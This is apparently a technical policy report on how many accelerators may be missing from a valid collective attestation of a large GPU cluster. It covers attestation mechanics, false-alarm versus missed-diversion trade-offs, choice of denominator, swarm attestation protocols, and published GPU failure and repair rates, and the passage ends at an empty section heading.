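# How many accelerators may be missing from a valid attestation of a GPU cluster

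## What is a collective attestation, and why does it need a rule about missing chips?

Attestation lets a computing device show a remote party what it is and what state it is in. Protected hardware inside the device produces a signed report, and the remote party checks the signature and the contents. A collective attestation is one verified statement about many devices, built from their individual reports.

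The group here is a cluster of AI accelerators, which are chips built for AI computation, such as data-centre GPUs. Developers train and run large AI models on clusters of many thousands of them, and governments may want to check what happens in these clusters. *Verification for International AI Governance*, by Harack, Trager and colleagues, argues that agreements between states on AI can depend on whether each state can tell that the others comply. It also concludes that rules on data-centre computation could become verifiable within a few years, given serious effort. In such an arrangement, the operator runs the cluster and has to show that it complies with the rules. The verifier, which might be a regulator or a treaty partner, checks this.

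Suppose the two sides agree on a roster, a list of every accelerator in the cluster, and the verifier asks each chip on it for a report. A chip that the operator has secretly sold or moved out of the verifier's reach cannot answer, but neither can a chip that broke down an hour ago. A large cluster always has some chips that are broken, restarting or under repair. Somebody has to decide how many chips may be missing, because honest operators will fail if every chip must report, and the collective statement proves very little if missing chips make no difference.

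### How one chip attests

Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, in *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*, describe remote attestation in general terms, for any kind of processor. For a GPU it goes roughly like this:

1. The verifier sends a challenge that contains a nonce, a random number that it uses only once. The chip must include this number in its report, so the operator cannot replay a report recorded last month.
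2. The chip's protected hardware takes measurements, which are cryptographic fingerprints of the firmware and settings.
3. The hardware signs the measurements and the nonce with a private key that only it can use. A chain of certificates ties that key to the manufacturer.
4. The verifier checks the signature, the certificates and the nonce. It then compares the measurements with reference values that the manufacturer publishes for genuine, unaltered firmware.

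NVIDIA's *GPU Claims* describes the result for a single GPU in about thirty fields, including whether the nonce matched, whether a certificate has been revoked and whether debugging is off. None of the fields records where the GPU is or what it is computing.

A chip can fail this procedure even if no one has tampered with it. Some of NVIDIA's Hopper GPUs have a repair mechanism that permanently switches off faulty memory channels. The GPU then works normally, but the repair changes its physical measurements, and NVIDIA warned customers that older driver versions did not recognise the change and would report a mismatch. The verifier can also fail. Intel (2026) offers an attestation service that by default forwards GPU evidence to NVIDIA's verification service. If NVIDIA's service is down or times out, Intel's service returns no result, and the nonce can expire during a long delay.

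A round is one occasion on which the verifier asks every chip on the roster to report. A chip on the roster is absent from a round if the verifier receives no valid report from it for any reason, such as a dead power supply, an outdated driver, a network fault or theft.

### How a cluster is put together, and how its reports combine

Accelerators come in nested groups. A typical NVIDIA H100 server holds eight GPUs and four switch chips that carry data between the GPUs. Newer systems use a whole rack as the unit, such as NVIDIA's Vera Rubin NVL72, which is now in full production and joins 72 GPUs and 36 CPUs. Racks fill a hall, and one site may have several halls or buildings. This grouping matters for counting missing accelerators because a fault in a shared part can stop a whole server or rack from responding at once.

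Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI data centres, ranks Colossus 2 in Memphis first by computing power in late 2026, with the equivalent of about 1.11 million H100s. OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene is second, with about 1.02 million. The record was 100,000 H100 equivalents in September 2024 and has doubled about every seven months. The number of physical chips at these sites is smaller than these figures, because a newer chip counts as more than one H100. A site may also contain more than one cluster, since Epoch AI groups buildings within roughly ten kilometres of each other, whether or not a network joins them.

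A verifier can attest a cluster by challenging every chip separately and tallying the results, but this is slow for big groups. Computer scientists have spent a decade on faster schemes, mostly for networks of small, cheap devices such as sensors and drones. Ahmadi, Le-Papin and colleagues (2024) reviewed 40 of these protocols in *On the Design and Security of Collective Remote Attestation Protocols*. In many of them, a device called an aggregator merges several signed reports into one. Other aggregators can then combine these merged reports, until a single compact report reaches the party that needs the answer.

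About three quarters of the protocols attest every device, and the rest attest a sample. Most return a list showing the state of each device, though some return a single yes or no for the whole group. Some protocols class a device that does not answer in time as unhealthy, as if it had reported altered software, while others class it separately as "unresponsive". The separate category is much more useful for a cluster of accelerators because it distinguishes a silent chip from one whose report gives positive evidence of a problem, such as unapproved firmware. An allowance for missing chips should cover only silent chips and those whose reports fail for a reason the operator can document, like the memory repair above.

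### What present products check

Vendors already sell attestation for GPUs, and most of it covers a single chip or server. NVIDIA's *Architecture* describes the procedure for an eight-GPU Hopper server. A tool counts the GPUs and switches, confirms that each is in the right security mode, and then attests the GPUs. It attests the switches only if the GPUs pass, then compares the connections between the devices with the expected layout. Every device must pass. According to NVIDIA's *Hopper Multi-GPU (PPCIE) Attestation Example*, the tool ensures that all devices have valid measurements. The user cannot change the built-in policy.

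NVIDIA's more general toolkit lets customers write their own pass rule. *Configuring attestation* explains how, and its sample rule requires every device's result to match. If customers don't write a rule, attestation fails by default when NVIDIA's single "overall result" is false. Intel's service passes on the same overall result along with a separate result for each GPU, and accepts at most eight GPUs per request. Neither company's documentation gives a formula for deriving the overall result from the individual ones. The natural reading is that every GPU must pass, but only the server tool's documentation makes this explicit.

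Rules of this kind can pass even when a GPU is missing. The sample rule checks a list of results that has entries only for devices that supplied evidence. If seven GPUs out of eight supply evidence and all seven pass, the condition "every result matches" is met. In the server tool, the layout check should catch the gap, since a server with a missing GPU does not have the expected connections. A cluster has no such fixed layout. A customer could write a rule that requires, say, 99% of the roster, but the software has no roster, so the verifier would have to supply one.

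Engineers from Microsoft, Intel and NVIDIA are drafting a common format for combined results. Kostal, Yeluri and colleagues (2026), in *EAT Attestation Result (EAR) profile for Intel® Trust Domain Extensions (TDX)*, cover a protected virtual machine with one or more GPUs attached. Under what they call an "all-or-nothing" rule, the customer releases its secrets only if every component passes. This is clearly right for their purpose, because the customer is about to hand over an encryption key and one compromised GPU may be enough to leak it. Their scheme also assumes that the hardware stays fixed after set-up, so plugging in a new GPU breaks the arrangement until there is a new attestation, whereas an operator of a big cluster swaps hardware routinely.

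NVIDIA's Fleet Intelligence, a monitoring service for owners of large numbers of GPUs, is the nearest thing to attestation of a whole cluster. It became generally available in May 2026, according to Converge Digest's *NVIDIA’s New GPU Fleet Intelligence Platform* (2026). Daily or on demand, a small program on each server collects signed measurements, NVIDIA's verification service returns a pass or fail for each, and the owner sees the results on a dashboard. The service can monitor Hopper GPUs but can attest only the newer Blackwell and Vera Rubin generations, which leaves out many of the chips now in use. Because the service is designed for owners, an outside verifier would need some assurance that the owner had enrolled every GPU.

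Attestation is also expanding to whole racks. In a conference talk in June, two NVIDIA engineers, Nertney and Gilson (2026), described what it takes to attest dozens of GPUs, processors and switches in a Vera Rubin rack as one trusted system. They named gaps in the standards for attestation policy as one of the open problems, and a rule about missing members would belong in those standards.

### Why "every chip must report" does not scale

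The running example in this report is a roster of 100,000 accelerators with one round a day. If every chip is an H100, that matches the largest site of September 2024 and has about a tenth of the computing power of today's largest. The roster would fill 12,500 servers of eight chips each, or about 1,390 racks of 72. One tenth of a percent of it is 100 chips.

Take a chip that is absent with probability p at the moment of the round, and assume for now that chips fail independently of one another. The chance that all n chips report is

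(1 − p)ⁿ.

Let p be 0.1%, for illustration. A server of eight chips then reports in full 99.2% of the time, and a rack of 72 about 93% of the time. For 100,000 chips the chance is about 3 in 10⁴⁴, so in practice a complete round never happens. For a complete round even every other day, p would have to fall to about 7 in a million, so each chip would have to be out of service for less than four minutes a year. Real chips do not fail independently, and shared faults change these figures somewhat, but no plausible correction would make the strict rule workable at this size.

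The verifier therefore has to set a reporting threshold, or quorum, which is the smallest share of the roster that must report for the round to be valid. The allowance is the largest number or share of chips that may be absent. A threshold of 99% gives an allowance of 1%, or 1,000 chips in the running example.

### False alarms and missed violations

Call the allowance A, the number of chips absent for genuine reasons G, and the number that the operator has diverted D. Diversion means moving chips away from their declared place or use without telling the verifier. The round passes if

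G + D ≤ A.

The rule can produce two kinds of error. If the operator is honest (D = 0) but G exceeds A, the round fails, which is a false alarm. If the operator has diverted chips but G + D still fits within A, the round passes and the verifier misses a violation. The operator can divert up to A − G chips and still pass. This number is the usable margin, the part of the allowance that genuine failures leave unused.

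Suppose 400 of the 100,000 chips are absent on a normal day. With an allowance of 1,000, the usable margin is 600 chips. If the verifier cuts the allowance to 500, the margin shrinks to 100. But then a single power fault that takes out two racks, or 144 chips, would raise the genuine absences to 544, and an honest operator would fail the round.

No choice of A avoids this, because the verifier sees only the sum G + D, in which a diverted chip and a dead one count the same. Raising A makes false alarms rarer but lets a violator divert more chips undetected, and lowering it does the opposite. To reduce both errors at once, the verifier needs either steadier hardware or information beyond the count, such as evidence of why particular chips are absent.

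With daily rounds, even a strict verifier will find false alarms hard to tolerate. A rule that wrongly fails an honest operator in 1% of rounds produces three or four false alarms a year at a single site, and between rival states each one looks like evidence of cheating. After enough of them, the verifier will start accepting failed rounds, and the threshold it applies will be looser than the written one.

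Searches have found no law, treaty draft, technical standard or research paper that sets a reporting threshold for AI clusters, though an unpublished draft could contain one. The closest is the all-or-nothing rule of Kostal and colleagues, which concerns secrets in one virtual machine. Harack and colleagues list political choices that any agreement has to make, including how certain the verifier must be of compliance. Setting an allowance for missing chips is one way to put a number on that certainty.

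## Which claims about a cluster can survive missing members?

How much a missing chip matters depends on what the verifier wants to establish. Suppose 400 of the 100,000 chips on the roster do not send valid reports, as on the normal day in the earlier example. From that round alone, the verifier can safely draw only some conclusions about the cluster.

### Claims about some chips and claims about every chip

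The claim "at least 95,000 chips on the roster are here and working" can survive missing members because it is about only some of the chips. Suppose the verifier counts 99,600 valid reports. Each chip signs with its own key, so none can be counted twice. Nothing that happened to the other 400 could make the claim false, and their return would only raise the count. An exporter who wants to know whether a buyer still has most of its chips needs little more than this.

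However, a GPU's report does not record where the GPU is, so claiming that the chips are "here" takes separate evidence. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes using either on-site inspectors or chips that attest their own location, which works only as long as nobody extracts a chip's private key. And if a round takes six hours, the verifier learns that each chip answered at some point in those six hours, but not that 99,600 chips were running at the same moment. Ahmadi and colleagues draw this distinction, and almost all the protocols they reviewed aim only for the weaker result, that each chip answered at some point during the round.

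"No chip on the roster ran a forbidden job yesterday" is a claim about every chip. To check it, the verifier would need each chip to log its work, which today's GPU reports do not cover. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, include such logs among possible ways to check an agreement, but warn of unsolved technical problems. Even if the logs existed and all 99,600 were clean, they would show only that at most 400 chips on the roster ran a forbidden job. More detail from the other 99,600 would not lower that number.

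Agreements on AI mostly need claims about every chip. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for international agreements. Its success criteria require that all new chips above a set amount of computing power enter monitored facilities and that no monitored facility violates the agreement. Baker and colleagues similarly distinguish checking that declared uses of computing power comply with the rules from checking that there are no undeclared uses. An operator needs only the chips that took part in a declared training run to show that the run complied, but it has to account for the rest of the cluster as well to rule out undeclared uses.

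Some claims about every chip can be verified even when chips are missing, because they leave a margin. One example is "total computation stayed below X". Suppose the limit is 2 million chip-hours a day for a cluster of 100,000 chips, which could deliver 2.4 million. If 99,600 chips report a total of 1.98 million chip-hours, the verifier has to assume that the other 400 ran at full capacity for the 24 hours since the previous round, which adds 9,600 chip-hours. The total is therefore at most 1,989,600, which is still below the limit.

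In general, if R is the computation that the reporting chips logged, m the number of missing chips and h the most that one chip can do between rounds, the claim is safe as long as

R + m × h < X.

With these figures, up to 833 chips could be missing. This number follows from the limit and the logs, so nobody has to negotiate it. It changes from day to day. If the reporting chips had logged 1.995 million chip-hours, the verifier could have accepted only 208 missing chips.

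A ban on certain jobs can also tolerate some missing chips if it covers only large jobs. Baker and colleagues restrict their review to uses of thousands of chips over several months. If the smallest job that matters needs 2,000 chips, 400 missing chips are too few to run it. But ten sites missing 400 chips each are missing 4,000 in total, so the verifier would have to add up the missing chips across every site that the same company or state controls.

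### A share of what?

A 99% threshold is undefined until the two sides agree which chips make up the total. They could count the chips delivered to the site, installed in racks, powered on, or assigned to a job.

The counts in the table are illustrative, because searches found no operator that publishes all four. The site has received 104,000 chips. Of these, 4,000 are in crates, on the spares shelf or back with the manufacturer, and the other 100,000 are in racks and make up the roster. When the operator has diverted no chips, 300 installed chips are switched off and 100 more fail to report, which leaves 99,600 valid reports. The right-hand columns show the same site after the operator has diverted 3,000 installed chips, with the same number of genuine faults. The verifier then receives 96,600 valid reports.

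| What the verifier divides by | Chips, honest day | Share reporting | Chips, 3,000 diverted | Share reporting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delivered | 104,000 | 95.8% | 104,000 | 92.9% |
| Installed, from a fixed roster | 100,000 | 99.6% | 100,000 | 96.6% |
| Installed, as the operator states it that day | 100,000 | 99.6% | 97,000 | 99.6% |
| Powered on | 99,700 | 99.9% | 96,700 | 99.9% |
| Assigned to a job (counting only their reports) | 95,000 | 99.9% | 95,000 | 99.9% |

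With a 99% threshold, the fixed roster gives the right answer on both days. The diversion doesn't show in the bottom three rows, because a chip that has left the building is not powered on and has no job, so it is counted in neither the numerator nor the denominator. An operator who controls the denominator could remove half the cluster and still score 99.9%.

Deliveries are harder to misstate, because the manufacturer and the shipper keep their own records. But an honest operator scores only 95.8% on that measure, so the allowance would have to exceed 4%, or more than 4,000 chips. It would be better to keep a fixed roster of installed chips and a separate list of crated chips, which an inspector can count and seal. A chip should be removed from the roster only with evidence, such as a dead board that the inspector has seen.

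Someone other than the operator also has to establish the starting count. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* suggests first locating the chips, through declarations backed by inspection or by monitoring the factories that make them, and then continuing to monitor the chips.

Powered-on chips can serve as the denominator if the verifier keeps checking which chips are off. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, requires the operator to switch off hardware when the available methods cannot give enough assurance about what it is doing. Inspectors or another approved mechanism must then continually confirm that it stays off. A chip that is off therefore counts as accounted for on the inspectors' evidence rather than the operator's word.

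Koopmanschap and Barten cite Epoch AI's estimate of 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide. Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of them to the companies that own them, and identified the facilities that house about 15% of the total, or roughly 3 million. If every chip in those facilities sent a valid report, the reports would cover all of the located chips but only about 15% of all chips. Epoch AI was looking only for large facilities, so a government with inspectors and sales records should find more. But even valid reports from every listed chip at every known site would leave out any chip that was never added to a roster.

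### Silent chips and failed checks

Researchers working on networks of small devices had to decide early how to handle members that do not answer. *SEDA* (Asokan, Brasser and colleagues, 2015) describes the first published protocol for attesting a swarm, a large group of connected devices. The verifier sends a challenge to one device, which passes it to its neighbours, and they pass it on until the requests form a tree. Each device checks the devices directly below it, adds up how many devices its branch covers and how many of them passed, and sends both totals up the tree. A session number stops any device from being counted in two branches.

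SEDA therefore gives the verifier a count, but the protocol accepts the swarm only if every device passed. A device that does not answer counts as compromised. Asokan and colleagues argue that the difference between a compromised device and an unreachable one can be ignored, because neither is working correctly. That is reasonable for the owner of a smart factory who wants everything to work. Banks, Kisiel and Korsholm object in their literature review *Remote Attestation* (2020) that this approach is not enough where uptime is critical, as in a hospital or a nuclear reactor. The objection is even stronger for a GPU cluster, where the rule would treat 400 ordinary breakdowns a day as tampering.

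*LIghtweight Swarm Attestation* (Carpent, ElDefrawy and colleagues, 2017) presents two protocols that return more information. In LISA-α, every device sends its own report and its neighbours only forward it, so the verifier can list which devices passed, which failed and which did not reply. In LISA-s, devices check one another and merge the results on the way to the verifier, which saves a lot of traffic. But a device that finds its own software altered sends no authentic report and may reset itself instead, so the verifier gets only two lists, "attested" and "no reply", and devices that failed the check appear in the second.

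Because LISA-s merges reports, the verifier also loses the results of a whole branch if the link between a device and the one above it drops at the wrong moment. In LISA-α, some of those reports may still get through. A cluster with one aggregator per rack would have the same weakness as LISA-s, since a single aggregator crash could leave 72 healthy chips out of the attestation.

A verifier of AI clusters should keep all three lists, because an inspector can examine a chip that failed its check right away, whereas a chip that did not respond may be in a repair queue or in another country. If the rule punishes failed checks but tolerates missing responses, an operator has a reason to unplug a chip that would fail. The verifier therefore cannot assume that unresponsive chips would have passed, and any allowance for them also lets the operator hide failures.

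Of the 40 protocols that Ahmadi and colleagues reviewed, only one accepts a group with some bad members. In that protocol, described in *Bloom Filter based Collective Remote Attestation for Dynamic Networks* (Frontera and Lazzeretti, 2021), devices check themselves and share the results until they all have roughly the same results. The swarm passes if the compromised share is below a threshold, but the threshold applies only to devices that take part. Frontera and Lazzeretti acknowledge that the verifier cannot detect compromised devices that stay silent, but they consider this harmless because healthy devices refuse to work with silent ones. This defence fails for a GPU cluster because a diverted accelerator can work without the chips left in the cluster.

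### What a threshold can do with one bit, a count, a list or a map

Carpent and colleagues also proposed a scale for how much a protocol tells the verifier, which they call Quality of Swarm Attestation, or QoSA. It has four grades:

- **binary:** one bit, which shows whether the whole swarm passed;
- **intermediate:** something in between, such as the number of devices that passed;
- **list:** the identity of each device that passed;
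- **full:** the list plus the topology, meaning which device connects to which.

If the result is a single bit, any threshold has to be built into the protocol. The designers could define the bit as "at least 99% passed", but then the verifier could not distinguish 99.9% from 99.1% or apply a stricter threshold later. Carpent and colleagues suggest running the lightweight binary version until something fails and only then asking for more detail. This would save nothing in a large cluster, because something has always failed.

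A count lets the verifier apply any threshold and track changes over time. Asokan and colleagues add that important devices can count for more than one, which would suit a cluster with different chip models. Suppose 20,000 of the cluster's 100,000 chips are a newer model with five times the computing power of the others. If 1,000 of the newer chips are missing, the cluster is missing 1% of its chips but 2.8% of its computing power.

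A count does not show *which* chips are missing. Suppose 400 are absent every day for 30 days. If repairs take a day, up to 12,000 different chips may have been out for one day each, which would be a lot of breakdowns but no sign of diversion. Or the same 400 chips may have been gone all month. Both cases give the same daily counts and the same total of 12,000 chip-days, but someone could have had 400 chips working together for a month only in the second case.

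A list lets the verifier tell the two cases apart by comparing names from one round to the next. The verifier can also ask the operator for evidence about a particular chip, and start checking for signs of physical tampering once a chip has been missing for a long time. A full list is a burden to send for small battery-powered devices, and Carpent and colleagues suggest sending only the names of the *unattested* devices when most are healthy. A data centre can easily send a full list, since 400 serial numbers take up only a few kilobytes. An operator is more likely to resist for reasons of secrecy, because the list reveals details of its hardware and repairs.

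Knowing the cluster's topology would help explain why chips are missing. A power fault is a likely cause if 72 missing chips all sit in one rack, but not if they are scattered over 72 racks. Ahmadi and colleagues know of no protocol that implements this grade, but a cluster hardly needs one, because its chips stay in place, unlike drones. A roster that gives each chip's rack and slot would serve most of the same purpose, provided that an inspector checks it occasionally.

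Random sampling can reduce the number of devices that need to be attested. Asokan and colleagues calculate that in swarms of more than 100,000 devices, attesting about 9% is enough to estimate the state of the swarm to within one percentage point, with 95% confidence. This works for a claim about the share of chips in a given state, but it is a poor basis for a claim about every chip, because a 9% sample would miss a single diverted chip 91 times out of 100.

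### Why the two-thirds quorum does not carry over

*Practical Byzantine Fault Tolerance* (Castro and Liskov, 1999) explains why fault-tolerant computing often uses a quorum of about two thirds. A service runs on n servers that all hold the same data, and up to f of them may be faulty, which includes returning false replies. The system has to be able to proceed after n − f replies, because the f faulty servers may never answer. But the servers that haven't replied may only be slow, in which case all f faulty servers could be among those that have. Then only n − 2f of the replies are sure to be correct, and these must outnumber the f that may be false, so n must be greater than 3f. The smallest system that works has 3f + 1 servers and waits for 2f + 1 of them to reply.

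In the running example, the formula would make a round valid with 66,667 reports, so 33,333 chips could be absent. The servers can tolerate absences because they are copies, and the purpose of the quorum is to make them agree on the information they all hold. Accelerators are not copies in this sense, so no other chip can supply a missing chip's record of what it did yesterday. Castro and Liskov also assume that servers fail independently, and they recommend giving each one a different administrator so that an attacker cannot compromise them all at once. A cluster has a single operator, who can choose which chips don't report. With a two-thirds quorum, the verifier could hold 66,667 flawless reports without knowing where the other third of the chips were.

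## How many accelerators are absent on an ordinary day?

In the earlier examples, 400 of 100,000 chips were absent on a normal day. That number was an illustration, and whether it is realistic depends on how often chips fail and how long they stay out of service. Operators have published a fair amount about failures but much less about repairs.

### The steady-state relation

Follow one chip for several years. It works for F days on average, then fails and stays out of service for R days on average. Each cycle lasts F + R days, so the share of time that the chip spends out of service is

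R / (F + R).

In a large cluster where chips fail and return at a steady pace, the same fraction gives the average share of the roster that is out at any moment. This share depends only on the two averages, however much individual repairs vary. When repairs are short compared with the time between failures, the average number of chips out is roughly the number of failures per day times the average repair time in days.

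Suppose each chip fails once every 1,000 days, so that a roster of 100,000 has about 100 failures a day. If an automatic restart fixes each failure within an hour, about 4 chips are absent at a typical moment. If each repair takes a technician a day, about 100 are absent, and if the operator has to wait five days for a replacement, nearly 500 are. Halving the repair time reduces absences as much as halving the failure rate.

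For the verifier, a "repair" lasts from when a chip becomes unable to report until it can report again. This includes the time before anyone notices the fault, the wait for a spare part and any tests that keep the chip offline. A shortage of parts can therefore raise the absence rate even if chips don't fail more often.

### How often servers fail

Operators mostly count failures by server, usually as failures per 1,000 server-days. A server-day is one server running for one day. The running example has 12,500 servers, so one failure per 1,000 server-days would mean 12 or 13 failures a day.

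*Revisiting Reliability in Large-Scale Machine Learning Research Clusters* (Kokolis, Kuchnik and colleagues, 2024) analyses 11 months of data from two Meta research clusters with about 24,000 A100 GPUs in total. It counts as failures the jobs on more than 128 GPUs that ended because a server stopped responding, or that failed within minutes of a serious hardware alarm. The larger cluster, with 16,000 GPUs, had 6.50 failures per 1,000 server-days, and the smaller one had 2.34. At these rates, the running example would have 81 or 29 server failures a day. The two clusters have the same design, but technicians replaced GPUs about three times as often in the larger one. The researchers suspect that heavier workloads wore out its GPUs.

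Failure rates varied widely around these averages. On the larger cluster, the 30-day average ranged from about 2.5 to 17.5 failures per 1,000 server-days. A driver bug raised it in late 2023, and a handful of servers with bad network links raised it again in the summer of 2024. The rate also tended to rise when Meta added a health check, because faults that had previously gone unnoticed were now counted. An honest operator's absence rate could therefore change several-fold within a year, partly because of its own decisions about what to check.

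Some figures are now available for chips newer than the A100, which came out in 2020. The counts in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) work out to about 3.0 hardware interruptions per 1,000 server-days while Meta was training Llama 3 on 16,384 H100s. *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (Wan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes two jobs, each on 1,200 servers with eight GPUs per server from the H100's generation, Hopper. ByteDance's system resolved 143 incidents in a three-month job and 80 in a one-month job by evicting servers, which means removing them from the job and bringing in spares. Those are rates of about 1.3 and 2.2 incidents per 1,000 server-days.

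The most recent data come from *From Detection to Recovery* (2026), by Lablup, which makes software for managing GPU clusters. The paper covers August to December 2025 on a cluster of 63 servers with 504 B200 GPUs, from NVIDIA's Blackwell generation. Lablup recorded 17 failures in 55 days, or 4.9 per 1,000 server-days. With so few failures, the true rate could be anywhere from about 3 to 8.

These rates are similar to those of 2022. BLOOM's training team had one or two GPU failures a week on 384 GPUs, according to the survey *Efficient Training of Large Language Models on Distributed Infrastructures* (2024). With eight GPUs to a server, that is 3 to 6 failures per 1,000 server-days. The studies' definitions differ too much to show whether chips are becoming more or less reliable, but all of these clusters had a long-run average between about 1 and 7 failures per 1,000 server-days.

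### How long they stay out

*Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems* (Cui, Ranjan and colleagues, 2025) estimates both inputs to the formula for Delta, an academic supercomputer in Illinois with 1,168 GPUs, using 855 days of records from January 2022 to May 2024. Its main figures cover 206 servers with either A100s or A40s, the A40 being an NVIDIA chip for lighter work. The average server went 67 hours between GPU errors and took 0.3 hours (18 minutes) to return to service. Availability was therefore 67 / 67.3, or about 99.5%, so a server would be out for about seven minutes a day.

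The true figure was probably better, because this calculation assumes that every GPU error stops the server. Cui and colleagues also added up the server time actually lost to GPU downtime. It came to 5,700 hours, or 0.13% of the total time for 206 servers over 855 days. A single faulty GPU produced more than half of all errors. When the researchers excluded the worst GPUs for each type of error, the average time between errors rose from 67 to 190 hours.

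The 18 minutes is also an average over events that are mostly reboots. One recovery took 23 hours, because the operators had to wait for other jobs on the server to finish before they could restart it. If a reboot doesn't help, the server stays out until someone replaces the GPU.

Cui and colleagues also estimate that operators need 5 to 20% more GPUs than a job uses. This range measures spare capacity, not the share of GPUs that are absent. They simulated a month-long job on 800 GPUs that stops whenever any one of them fails. With a 1% chance of failure per hour and a recovery time of 40 minutes, the job needed 160 extra GPUs, or 20%. With a recovery time of five minutes, it needed 5%. If the 1% applies to each GPU, the steady-state formula puts only 0.7% of the GPUs out of service in the 40-minute case. The share of spares is much larger because every failure stops the whole job.

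Replacing hardware takes far longer than rebooting it. In *Nonuniform-Tensor-Parallelism*, Arfeen, Gopireddy and colleagues at NVIDIA and Carnegie Mellon University (2025) simulated a cluster with the failure rate from Llama 3's training. They assumed that hardware repairs take three or five days and that recovery from software failures takes three hours. They say the hardware repair times may be optimistic for chips in high demand. Over 15 simulated days, more than 0.1% of the GPUs were out of service 81% of the time.

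The estimates of R range from 18 minutes to five days. The table shows the formula's results for the failure rates above, assuming that each failure takes one whole server offline.

| Source of the failure rate | Failures per 1,000 server-days | Share out if each lasts 1 hour | 1 day | 5 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wan and colleagues, three-month job (evictions) | 1.3 | 0.01% | 0.13% | 0.7% |
| Kokolis and colleagues, smaller cluster | 2.3 | 0.01% | 0.23% | 1.2% |
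| *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* | 3.0 | 0.01% | 0.3% | 1.5% |
| Lablup | 4.9 | 0.02% | 0.5% | 2.4% |
| Kokolis and colleagues, larger cluster | 6.5 | 0.03% | 0.6% | 3.1% |

The absence rate increases about fivefold from the top row to the bottom row, but more than a hundredfold as repair time increases from one hour to five days. Uncertainty about repair times therefore matters much more than uncertainty about failure rates.

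Reboots will cause few absences if a round stays open for six hours and chips can retry, because a server that reboots in 18 minutes will still report in time. Most absent chips will be waiting for a technician or a replacement part.

### One chip or the whole server?

Llama 3 is the best-documented large training run, and it shows that the number of absent accelerators depends heavily on what the operator removes after a failure. Meta recorded 466 interruptions in 54 days. It had planned 47 of them, for firmware upgrades or changes to the configuration or the data, and the other 419 were unexpected. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* lists the unexpected interruptions by cause. The counts add up to 419, but the printed percentage for faulty GPUs is too low for its count of 148. Meta attributes about 78% of the 419, or roughly 327, to confirmed or suspected hardware problems.

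That makes about six hardware interruptions a day. If each one puts a single chip out of service for three to five days, as in the simulation by Arfeen and colleagues, then 18 to 30 chips are out at any time, or 0.11 to 0.18% of 16,384. But each of Meta's servers holds eight GPUs. If the whole server goes out each time, 145 to 242 chips are out, or 0.9 to 1.5%. At the same rates, the roster of 100,000 would have about 110 to 180 absent chips in the first case and 890 to 1,480 in the second.

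Operators generally service whole servers rather than single GPUs. In Meta's research clusters, a server that fails a health check gets no new jobs until it passes all of them, and Delta's staff reset the entire server even if only one GPU has a fault. But a server that gets no jobs may still be switched on, with seven healthy GPUs that can sign reports. All eight are absent only when a technician shuts the server down or removes it. The share of absent chips should therefore fall somewhere between the two estimates, depending on how long broken servers stay powered on before repair.

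Kokolis and colleagues expected the rack to replace the server as the unit of repair in systems that join 72 GPUs in one rack. At Llama 3's failure rate, such a rack would have a hardware fault about every 38 days. If the operator shut down the whole rack for one day each time, 2.6% of all chips would be out on average. Three-day repairs would raise the average to more than 7%. Arfeen and colleagues expect higher failure rates in these racks than in Llama 3's servers, because the racks contain more components.

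Operators have a strong incentive to keep the rest of the rack running rather than lose so much capacity. Arfeen and colleagues propose a method that lets a group of 64 GPUs continue with 62 after losing two. They calculate that without such a method, failures in 0.1% of the GPUs can reduce the usable share of a cluster to 94%, because each failure idles a group of 64. But the healthy GPUs in an idle group can still report as long as they have power. Using lost training capacity to estimate the number of absent chips in such a cluster could therefore overstate it about sixtyfold.

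The B200s that Lablup studied were in ordinary eight-GPU servers, so the study does not measure how long racks stay down. An operator with rack-scale systems may need a different allowance from one with the same number of chips in separate servers, depending on how it makes repairs.

### Interrupted jobs and absent chips

Most of these studies investigate why training jobs stop, but a job can stop even when every chip can still sign a report.

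*Leto* (Kim, Kim and Kim, 2026) distinguishes failures after which training can resume on the same hardware from those that require a reset, repair or replacement. For instance, a GPU can stop a memory error from spreading by ending the affected program, and can then run a new one without a reset. A brief network outage can leave a job hanging even after the connection returns. In both cases, the chip could answer a challenge within minutes.

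It is less clear how common such failures are. Kim and colleagues cite one study in which restarting on the same hardware resolved 22.7% of failures at ByteDance, and another, of 256 GPUs, which found that restarting the training programs can resolve 73%. The ByteDance study, by Wan and colleagues, examined 19 jobs on at least 9,600 GPUs each. ByteDance's system tries a plain restart only after its tests have found nothing wrong, so a restart might also have resolved some of the other failures. Immediately evicting a server resolved another 32.5%, and reverting to an earlier version of the code resolved 9.2%.

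Dead chips may account for few of the incidents in ByteDance's wider records. Wan and colleagues counted about 55,000 incidents over three months in all of the company's language-model training jobs. In 9,582 of them, engineers stopped the job themselves to change the code or data. Only 76 were in the category "GPU unavailable", the clearest case of a chip that cannot report. The largest category, with almost 20,000 incidents, was errors in CUDA, NVIDIA's software for running programs on GPUs. These errors can come from broken hardware or from a bug in the user's code, so the true number of chips that could not report was probably well above 76.

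Lablup's 17 failures can be sorted the same way. In four, a GPU dropped off its server's internal connection or the whole server became unreachable, so at least one chip would have stopped responding. Six required a GPU reset, which normally takes a chip offline only briefly. Two were memory errors that restarting the program could clear. The other five were varied and included slowdowns. Fewer than half of the 17 may have caused an absence long enough for a daily round to detect.

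A slow chip can be useless for training and still report normally. *MCCL* (Ferrero, Castellano et al., 2026) discusses "gray failures", in which a component keeps working at reduced speed, for example because it is overheating or a cable has degraded. One slow server can hold back thousands of GPUs, so operators remove it from the job. Lablup's operators repeatedly excluded two servers for this reason. When ByteDance's system cannot quickly find the source of a fault, it removes a whole group of about eight servers, although usually only one or two are faulty. The rest can be tested later. All of these servers would count as failures in a training log, but most of them could probably pass attestation.

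The same machines also tend to fail repeatedly. Three of Lablup's 63 servers accounted for more than half of all exclusions, and Meta identified 40 "lemon" servers that repeatedly caused jobs to fail in its two research clusters, between 1 and 2% of the servers in each. If a verifier finds the same serial numbers missing repeatedly, that alone is therefore not a sign of diversion.

### Absences that failure counts leave out

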